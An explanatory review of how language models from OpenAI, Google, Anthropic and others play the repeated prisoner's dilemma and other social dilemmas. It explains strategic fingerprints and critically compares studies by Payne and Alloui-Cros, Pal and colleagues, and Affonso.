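# Strategic fingerprints of language models in canonical games, and whether training can reshape them

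## Repeated games, strategies and how a language model's play is measured

A strategic fingerprint describes how a particular language model plays a repeated game. It gives the probability that the model cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They produce text, and a single letter can stand for a move, so researchers can have them play the same games that people have played in experiments since the 1950s. Models from different developers play these games differently. Some keep cooperating with a partner who has cheated them, some never cooperate with that partner again, and some defect from the start. These differences matter more as people let models negotiate and buy things for them, which raises the question of whether a developer or a user can change how a model plays.

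### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs, with your own points first, are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation payoff (T), the 3 the reward (R), the 1 the punishment (P) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so the condition holds.

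Defecting earns you more points whatever your partner does: 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Two players who both see this will defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. People rarely do, and even in single-round games about 37 per cent of human choices are cooperative, according to earlier meta-analyses. Affonso (2026) uses this figure as a benchmark for models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality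 but diverge on cooperation*.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish a partner's earlier moves. Whether this makes cooperation rational depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain, even after watching the other cooperate for nine rounds. If a player thinks there is some chance that the partner reciprocates cooperation, it can be rational to cooperate until shortly before the end. In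 long games of known length, people play much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that another follows. This is the shadow of the future. Let the partner play grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until you defect once and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

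If you defect now, you collect 5 once. After that the partner defects in every round, your best reply is to defect as well, and you earn 1 a round for as long as the game lasts:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Permanent cooperation is at least as good as immediate defection when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Delaying defection does not help, because the player faces the same choice in every round as in the first. When δ is 0.9, permanent cooperation yields 30 points and immediate defection yields 14. When δ is 0.25, cooperation yields 4 points and defection yields more, about 5.3.

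Above the threshold, cooperation is one possible equilibrium, but two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 human subjects to see how people play. By their seventh repeated game, people opened with cooperation 49 per cent of the time where δ was high enough to support it, and 14 per cent of the time where it was not. Under a stricter condition, cooperating must still be the better choice when the partner is as likely to be an unconditional defector as a grim-trigger player, which raises the threshold to 0.6 for the payoffs above. Even in games that met this condition, only 56 per cent of opening moves were cooperative. Theory therefore rules out little when δ is high enough, and one has to observe how a given player, human or machine, behaves.

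### Four classical strategies

Experimenters often have a model play against simple programs whose behaviour they know exactly, such as grim trigger, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its own last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0.

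The differences show up after a mistake. Suppose two copies of the same strategy are cooperating and one defects by accident. Two grim-trigger players never return to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect once and then return to cooperation. However, win-stay, lose-shift does badly against always defect, because it cooperates every second round and scores nothing in those rounds.

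Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of the prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980 for submitted programs, with 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code of the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat came first in about 63 per cent of the runs. They also found that the original set of opponents was especially favourable to it, which fits the wider lesson that no strategy is best against every set of opponents.

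### The fingerprint

After any round, a player is in one of four situations. Writing one's own move first, these are CC (both cooperated), CD (I cooperated and my partner defected), DC (I defected and my partner cooperated) and DD (both defected). The fingerprint is the probability of cooperating next in each of them: P(C|CC), P(C|CD), P(C|DC) and P(C|DD). Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, brought the term into use for language models, but the four numbers are older. Game theorists call a rule of this kind a memory-one strategy, since it looks back one round only. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) gives the full notation, which adds a fifth number for the opening move. The classical strategies then look like this:

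| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a language model, researchers estimate the numbers by counting. Here is an invented match of ten rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
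|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | D | D |
| Partner | C | D | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The count starts with the model's move in round 2, because round 1 has no previous round. Both players cooperated in rounds 1, 5, 6 and 8, and the model's next moves were C, C, C and D, so P(C|CC) is 3/4. In rounds 2 and 7 the model cooperated while its partner defected, and the model's next moves were D and C, so P(C|CD) is 1/2. In rounds 4 and 9 the model defected while its partner cooperated, and the model's next moves were C and D, so P(C|DC) is also 1/2. Both defected in round 3, and the model defected again, so P(C|DD) is 0/1, which is weak evidence because it comes from a single observation. The count excludes the outcome of round 10 because no move follows it.

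The model's cooperation rate in this match is 6 out of 10. That figure is easier to report, but it depends on the partner as much as on the model. Take a second invented model with the fingerprint 0.95, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10, in the same order as the table, and let it play a long match against a partner who always defects. Only CD and DD can then occur. If c is the model's long-run rate of cooperation, it must satisfy

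c = 0.20c + 0.10(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.11. Against a partner who always cooperates, only CC and DC occur, the equation becomes c = 0.95c + 0.50(1 − c), and c is 0.91. Against a partner who tosses a coin it is 0.41. The model follows one rule throughout, yet its cooperation rate runs from 11 to 91 per cent. Two studies that report different rates for the same model may therefore disagree about nothing except the opponents they chose.

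Different strategies can also produce the same play. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all cooperate every time with a cooperative partner, so those matches can't distinguish them. An experiment must include some defection to reveal much about a model's rule, and if the model itself never defects, P(C|DC) and P(C|DD) can't be estimated no matter how many rounds it plays. The four probabilities also can't fully describe a player that keeps punishing a defection for five rounds or bases its moves on how many rounds are left. The arithmetic above assumed a fixed fingerprint, but experiments need to test whether a real model's fingerprint changes with the partner or the horizon.

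### Other games

The prisoner's dilemma is one of many social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives conflict with maximizing the group's total payoff. In a public goods game, several players each decide how much to put into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each point contributed returns 0.4 points to the giver but creates 1.6 for the group. People contribute about 38 per cent of what they have, according to human data collected by Affonso.

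In a trust game, one player sends some money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. People send about half their money and return about 37 per cent of the tripled sum. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People offer 40 per cent on average and sometimes reject unfair offers, although a purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount. In coordination games, both players gain by matching their choices, so they have less temptation to exploit each other, or none. The difficulty is guessing what the other will do.

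*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, tabulates how often each model takes each action after a given action by its co-player, in games including the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game. This is coarser than a four-number fingerprint because it leaves out the model's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift would therefore look inconsistent in its response to a co-player's cooperation, because it cooperates after CC and defects after DC.

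### How a model plays

A model takes part in a game by reading a prompt and writing an answer. Affonso uses a three-part format that Akata and colleagues developed. The prompt contains the rules and payoffs in words, both players' choices in each round so far, and a request for the next choice. The experimenter's program reads the answer, adds the new round to the history and sends the longer prompt. The model's weights stay the same between rounds, so the prompt is its only source of information about this partner.

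The wording of a prompt can therefore affect how a model plays. The prisoner's dilemma prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the game, calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", and suggests tit-for-tat as a pattern to consider. A model trained on text about Axelrod may respond to those words as much as to the payoffs. Affonso replaces the option names with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F or Q and X, and changes the pair from trial to trial. Affonso also shuffles the order of the options, so that a preference for one letter or for the first option listed is not mistaken for cooperation.

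Experimenters must also decide what to tell the model about the game's length. Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds, usually ten, so backward induction applies. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt states only that there is a good chance the game will continue. It also omits the name of the game and shows only the ten most recent rounds, so a defection in round 2 is no longer visible by round 13. Stating a maximum length would undermine this design, because players who know an upper limit can start the induction from there.

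The measured strategy also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how the software picks each piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature 1 the software draws according to those probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely option. If a model answers with a single letter and gives cooperation a 60 per cent probability after mutual cooperation, its measured P(C|CC) would be near 0.6 at temperature 1 and exactly 1 at temperature 0. Fingerprints taken at different temperatures are therefore not strictly comparable. Affonso ran all trials at temperature 1.

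### How a model is trained

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next piece of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably respond to a question by answering it. Post-training covers all the changes developers make to the weights after pretraining.

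Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction task as pretraining but trains the model on examples of the desired response, so someone has to know the right answer beforehand. To teach tit-for-tat this way, one would write thousands of match histories, label each with the move tit-for-tat would make, and train the model to predict that move.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the moves the model produces. A program rewards each move, and the update makes the move more likely in proportion to its reward. Most versions first subtract an average reward, so moves that score below it become less likely. The reward could be the points from the payoff table, or a rating from people or another model. What the model learns in a game depends heavily on its training partners. Against an unconditional cooperator, the model earns more points by defecting in every round, but a grim-trigger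 partner responds to the first defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

Retraining every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers freeze the original weights and train a small correction called a low-rank adapter. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

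### What counts as reshaping a tendency

When a model seems to cooperate more after a new instruction or a round of training, the first check is whether its average cooperation rate changes with the game, the wording and the opponents held the same. If the opponents differ, the comparison means little, because a change of opponent alone can shift the rate a lot.

A change in the average cooperation rate doesn't show whether the model's conditional rule has changed, or in which of the four situations. Suppose the second invented model's P(C|CD) rises from 0.20 to 0.60, so that it now usually cooperates with a partner that has just exploited it. Its cooperation rate against an unconditional defector rises from 11 to 20 per cent, but its rate against an unconditional cooperator stays at 91 per cent, so a test that used only partners that always cooperate would miss the change. If training instead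 raised all four probabilities to 1, the average cooperation rate would be very high, but any partner could exploit the model.

The next measure is whether the intervention's effects carry over to games, partners and wordings it did not include. A model trained on the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat may have learned something about reciprocity, or it may have learned only to answer "J", the label of one of the moves. Changing the letters exposes the crudest shortcuts. An unfamiliar opponent, a public goods game or a story about two competing firms is a harder test.

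The last test is whether the change survives pressures such as a prompt that tells the model to maximise its own score, or later training for an unrelated purpose. An instruction stops affecting play once it is no longer in the prompt, whereas a change to the weights persists across conversations. Further training can still overwrite that change, and a contrary prompt may override it for the length of a match.

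## Iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models

In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros entered small language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and reported that each company's models had a distinctive and persistent style. They described Google's Gemini as ruthless, OpenAI's models as trusting and Anthropic's Claude as forgiving. Their data only partly support this. OpenAI's model cooperated more often than Google's in all seven tournaments, but the models' fingerprints changed a lot depending on their partners. A 2026 study that gave larger models a neutral prompt found that models from all three companies respond to exploitation in the same way.

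### How the tournaments worked

Six of the tournaments started with two copies each of two language models and ten classical strategies, for a total of 24 players. The strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, along with two variants of tit-for-tat, a generous one that forgives one defection in ten and a suspicious one that opens with a defection. The other five were a random player, a Bayesian player that infers its partner's strategy from the partner's moves and picks the best reply, an alternator, a prober that defects early to test its partner, and a gradual player whose punishments get longer with each new defection.

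Each tournament had five phases of 276 matches, with every player meeting every other player once per phase. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round the match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the older pair, played one tournament at 10 per cent and one at 25 per cent. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played at 10, 25 and 75 per cent, then again at 10 per cent with a random player put back into the population in every phase. In the seventh tournament, also at 10 per cent, the newer pair played against Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player, with four copies of each.

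For every move, the model received the rules, the payoffs, the termination probability, up to 20 earlier moves of the match and the goal of maximising its total score. It wrote a short reason and then the letter C or D. This produced 31,949 decisions.

After each phase, a program updated the number of copies of each strategy:

new copies = old copies × (own score per move ÷ average score per move)²

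The average counts each strategy once, however many copies it has. The program then rounded the results and restored the total to its original size. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a third copy, since 2 × 1.12² is just over 2.5, and it lost a copy if it scored more than about 13 per cent below the average. The number of copies is therefore a coarse measure of success. In the 25 per cent tournament with the newer models, no strategy gained or lost a copy.

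### Cooperation rates and fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros report these cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Tournament | OpenAI | Gemini | Claude | Moves by language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% termination | 80.9 | 63.1 | – | 4,229 |
| Older models, 25% | 80.2 | 47.3 | – | 1,800 |
| Newer models, 10% | 87.6 | 85.2 | – | 5,290 |
| Newer models, 25% | 87.1 | 76.8 | – | 1,729 |
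| Newer models, 75% | 95.7 | 2.2 | – | 1,572 |
| Newer models, 10%, random players added | 87.3 | 84.4 | – | 4,974 |
| Three companies, 10% | 95.7 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 12,355 |

In these tournaments, the chance that a match ends after each round is 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so the probability δ that another round follows is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The first two values of δ are above both the 0.5 threshold for cooperation and the stricter threshold of 0.6, while the third is below both. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat OpenAI's steady cooperation across the 10 and 25 per cent tournaments as a failure to adapt, but theory does not require a change there. Against a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.75, permanent cooperation yields an expected 12 points and immediate defection yields 8.

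The fingerprints of the newer models in the other tournaments look like this:

| Model and tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o mini, 10%, random players added | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o mini, three companies | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
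| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10%, random players added | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three companies | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, three companies | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

All three models almost always cooperate after mutual cooperation, but they differ after a defection. In the three-company tournament, Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time after its partner exploited it, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. Claude was also the most likely to return to cooperation after it had exploited its partner. This did not hurt Claude much, as the tournament ended with six copies each of Gemini and the Bayesian player, five of Claude and three of GPT-4o mini.

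However, GPT-4o mini's probability of cooperating after exploitation was 0.155, 0.234 and 0.473 in three tournaments that had the same prompt and termination probability and differed only in the other players. The model reads the history of the match, so it may respond differently to a defection by a partner who has cooperated ten times than to one by a partner who defects every second round. The number in the table averages over both cases, and the mix depends on the other players. GPT-4o mini's figure was above Gemini's in all three tournaments, even though the probabilities changed.

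The partners may also explain Gemini's unusually high cooperation rate in the three-company tournament. Its four probabilities were close to those from the tournament with added random players, so more cooperative partners could have raised its rate without any change in its rule. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead suggest that Gemini recognised its opponents as more than simple automatons and adjusted.

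### The 75 per cent tournament

In the tournament where matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, Gemini cooperated in 2.2 per cent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7 per cent. GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, and by the end only 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit-for-tat remained.

The language models made 1,572 moves in these short matches, and adding up the copies present in each phase shows that 1,173 of them, about three quarters, were opening moves. The tournament therefore mostly measured whether a model opens with cooperation and shows little about how it responds to its partner. Both survivors open with defection. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which are not naive strategies, died out too.

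GPT-4o mini made fewer than 200 moves in this tournament, and they look more like conditional cooperation with a generous opening than the unconditional cooperation Payne and Alloui-Cros describe. It never defected first, but it retaliated five times against a partner that had exploited it, and each of those matches then ended immediately. The reported probability of cooperating after exploitation, 0.167, matches one return to cooperation in six cases. Opening with cooperation still lost it points. With δ at 0.25, defection is the recommended opening under standard theory, and Gemini opened that way almost every time.

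### What the written reasons show

The researchers had two language models, a Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku, label a random 10 per cent sample of the reasons. The labels recorded whether each reason mentioned how long the match might last and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent. The two models agreed on 84 per cent of the labels for match length and 87 per cent of those for opponents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for match length and 0.60 for opponents. The models disagreed mainly because Claude counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves as a hypothesis, while Gemini counted only descriptions of what kind of player the opponent was.

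Where both coders agreed, Gemini's reasons mentioned the match length 65 per cent of the time when the termination probability was 10 per cent, 55 per cent when it was 25 per cent and 99 per cent when it was 75 per cent. OpenAI's models mentioned it in 58, 43 and 30 per cent of their reasons, though the last figure is based on only ten reasons. After a partner defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time if their reason discussed the opponent and never if it did not. Gemini retaliated 97 per cent of the time if its reason discussed the opponent and 85 per cent if it did not.

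Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' written reasoning helps produce their decisions rather than justifying them afterwards. One of the revealing errors they point to occurred in the 75 per cent tournament, when Gemini put the expected length of the match at four rounds instead of 1.33, reasoned that this made cooperation worthwhile, and made one of its very rare cooperative moves.

The stated reason could plausibly influence the move, since it comes first in the same text. But the correlations are weaker evidence of this than they look. A partner's defection could cause both the comment about the partner and the retaliation. And "they defected, so I will defect" already counts as a hypothesis about the opponent on Claude's looser reading, so part of the link may come from the coding. A better test, which Payne and Alloui-Cros did not run, would be to edit the reason, keep the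 history the same, and check whether the move changes.

They also argue that the models can't simply be recalling published strategies, because models presumably trained on the same literature play differently. But different post-training could also lead two models to recall different parts of that literature.

### How persistent the differences are

The best evidence for a persistent difference is that OpenAI's model cooperated more than Gemini in all seven tournaments, across two generations of models. But each condition ran only once, so how much the rates vary between runs is unknown. In the ordinary 10 per cent tournament, the cooperation rates of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were only 2.4 points apart. The models also ran at different sampling temperatures, 0.7 for GPT-4o mini and Claude and the default setting for Gemini.

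At 10 per cent termination, Gemini's own level rose from 63.1 per cent in the older model to 85.2 per cent in the newer one, a bigger change than the gap between the two companies in either of those tournaments. Later studies run their own experiments several times, which makes such gaps easier to judge. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same payoffs with 30 runs per condition and includes Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats each tournament 20 times.

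The claim that language models are highly competitive also needs qualifying, because the models ranked between fourth and ninth out of twelve by points per move in the six tournaments with all ten classical strategies.

Microsoft researchers Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) reached a more favourable verdict in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. They had models play against 240 classical strategies, in matches that lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. However, they never name the models, so their results can't be used to compare companies. In their introduction, they say that models adapt more slowly than people when a partner switches strategy, but in their results they report 3.7 rounds for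 a model and 5.4 for ten human players. Their payoffs are also puzzling, because they list 4.25 points for a model that cooperates 81 per cent of the time, and such a player can't average more than about 3.4 points a round.

### Five larger models and a neutral prompt

The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* noted that Payne and Alloui-Cros had used small and sometimes old models, leaving open whether larger ones would play the same way. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested five larger or newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The group includes Martin Nowak, a Harvard mathematician known for his work on the evolution of cooperation.

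They object that fingerprints counted from matches are cumulative statistics and not strategies, because the model responds to a long history and not only to the last round. So they mostly did without matches. Their prompt gives the payoffs, describes one previous round and asks for the next move. They asked each model 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes, and 50 times about the opening. The options are L and R, the prompt never mentions cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, and the model must answer with a single letter. Here is how often each model chose L, the cooperative option, out of 50:

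| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

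Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported it, so the 50 trials mostly show how consistently each model answers one exact prompt. L was always the cooperative option and always came first, which makes Llama's choices hard to interpret. When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Llama still chose L in all 50 trials, which could be cooperation or a preference for the letter. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never chose L in that version, and Gemini chose it eight times.

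#### Are these good strategies?

Pal and colleagues sort the five models' strategies into classes from game theory. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. A partner is a Nash equilibrium strategy that also cooperates fully with its copy, and a rival is a strategy that no opponent ever outscores. All five strategies are partners in an infinitely long game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's remain partners when the game has a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round.

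Forgiver shows why such a small change matters. Against an unconditional defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so any chance that the game will stop makes defecting the better choice. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping, the defector averages about 3.01 points a round, against 3 for mutual cooperation. With a 50 per cent chance, it averages 3.67. A strategy can therefore fail the Nash test whether the gain from defecting against it is tiny or large.

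#### Changing the horizon and the payoffs

Next, the researchers added a sentence saying that the interaction had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of ending after each round. Claude played Forgiver at every probability. Llama switched to grim trigger as soon as the sentence appeared, and the probability made almost no difference. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection varied with no clear pattern. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the probability rose, as expected. Gemini's cooperative openings fell from 49 to 37, 25 and 23 out of 50, and GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting its partner fell from 43 to 9.

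Even at 50 per cent, δ is 0.5, exactly the threshold, so continuing to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner is still defensible. But Claude punishes defection too briefly for such a game.

In another test, the researchers changed the payoffs to 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for exploiting a cooperator and x for mutual defection, where x is what a player gives up by cooperating. As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's cooperative openings fell from 46 to 5, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 49 to 24. GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger. Llama's cooperation after being exploited varied irregularly, from 43 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 5 and 22 at x = 8. Claude stayed with Forgiver throughout. Against Forgiver, an unconditional defector alternates between earning 10 + x and x. Its average of 5 + x exceeds the 10 points from mutual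 cooperation when x is above 5, and reaches 14 a round at x = 9.

Pal and colleagues also computed how the five strategies would do against each other in 15 tournaments, one for each variant without a competitive or cooperative instruction. They write that Claude won 12 of them when each strategy also played a copy of itself, but in their detailed tables it came first or tied for first in only seven. Gemini and GPT-4o won most of the tournaments in which cooperating meant giving up a lot of payoff.

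#### Real matches of ten rounds

The models also played each other for ten rounds, with one match per pairing. When the prompt stated that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it stated exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its matches and the other four models never defected. It is odd that Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last round, because they always defected in the single-round game, which also has no later round. The nine rounds of cooperation in the prompt seem to have made the difference.

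#### One added sentence

Adding a single sentence to the instructions changed the models' behavior the most. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models defected after every outcome. With "Be a saint", four cooperated after every outcome, but Llama still punished exploitation. "Maximize your own number of points" changed Claude from a Forgiver to an unconditional defector and made Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost unconditionally, while GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation and continued it. Payne and Alloui-Cros had put a similar goal in their prompt, yet their models cooperated most of the time, so the effect of such an instruction must depend on the model or the rest of the prompt.

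### Where the two studies agree

Both studies find that models from all three companies nearly always continue mutual cooperation when the game is likely to continue. In both, Gemini rarely returns to cooperation after exploiting its partner, and it cooperates less often in the first round when the game is likely to be short. Of the three companies' models, Claude is the most likely to return to cooperation after its own defection or after mutual defection.

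The results conflict on how models respond to being exploited, which is where Payne and Alloui-Cros found their clearest contrast. Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63 per cent of the time in their three-company tournament, but Claude Sonnet 4 never did in 50 trials, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o or GPT-5. OpenAI's models weren't consistently trusting either. GPT-4o mini always opened with cooperation when matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected in a single-round game.

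The studies differ in model size, wording, temperature and whether the model writes a reason first, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The amount of history in the prompt probably contributes. When Pal and colleagues described two previous rounds instead of one, Claude's response to having exploited its partner depended on the earlier round. It returned to cooperation in all 50 trials if its defection had answered a defection by the partner, and in none if its defection had ended mutual cooperation. A four-number fingerprint can't represent that rule, and one estimated from real matches would depend on how often each case occurred.

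Company may be the wrong unit of comparison. In the neutral version of the game, GPT-4o's answers are closer to Gemini 2.5 Pro's than to GPT-5's, and GPT-5's are closest to Claude's. Affonso likewise finds that cooperation differs between model generations as well as companies, over a much wider range of games.

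## Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models scored similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes this spread mainly to the developer and its training methods. The data clearly show that models differ and that a company's next model may play quite unlike its last one. They are much weaker evidence of what causes the differences, partly because the models did not all face the same partners.

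### Two experiments with different partners

Ten of the games measure cooperation. They include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a commons dilemma, in which a shared stock of 100 units collapses if the players together take more than 70. The other 28 include auctions, bargaining games, trust games and games of chicken.

Two of the four prisoner's dilemmas are unusual because players who take turns exploiting each other do at least as well as players who always cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points a round in both games. A player who exploits a cooperator earns 7 points in one game and 6 in the other, while the exploited player gets 0, so taking turns averages 3.5 points a round in the first game and 3 in the second. Some defection in these games could therefore be a form of cooperation, although it's impossible to tell from the average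 rates whether any model did this.

The data come from two experiments. In the first, 16 mostly cheaper models played against each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination. In the second, nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. The second experiment produced 3,937 of the 51,906 trials, less than 8 per cent, and included all four Claude models at the top of the cooperation ranking.

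### Narrow and wide spreads

Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and strategic depth scores from 0.54 to 0.90. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For the 25 published cooperation rates it comes to about 0.5. Affonso describes the cooperation gap as 48-fold, but that ratio depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano's very low rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent, which would put the ratio between 38 and 72. The gap of 70 percentage points is a more robust measure.

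The contrast between the two kinds of game is probably real, but the measures exaggerate it. A cooperation rate counts only the model's own moves, while a coordination rate counts the rounds in which both players' choices match, so it also depends on the partner. Against a partner who picks one of two options at random, every model would score about 0.5, however good it was at coordinating.

At least one benchmark for rational play also looks wrong. In the money request game, as the supplement describes it, two players each ask for 11 to 20 dollars and the lower request wins, with ties split. Affonso gives the equilibrium as 15 each. But a player who asks for 14 against 15 would get 14 dollars instead of half of 15, and the same incentive to undercut continues down to 11.

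Cooperation and trust went together in some models. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest trust index, 0.03, and Claude Opus 4.5 the highest, 0.66. In bargaining, models playing each other demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. Affonso finds that the more cooperative models did not demand less, so a high cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to how much a model will concede in a negotiation.

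### How much the developer explains

Affonso calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, ahead of model size, reasoning ability and generation. The supporting table lists only averages and ranges for each developer and does not compare the predictors.

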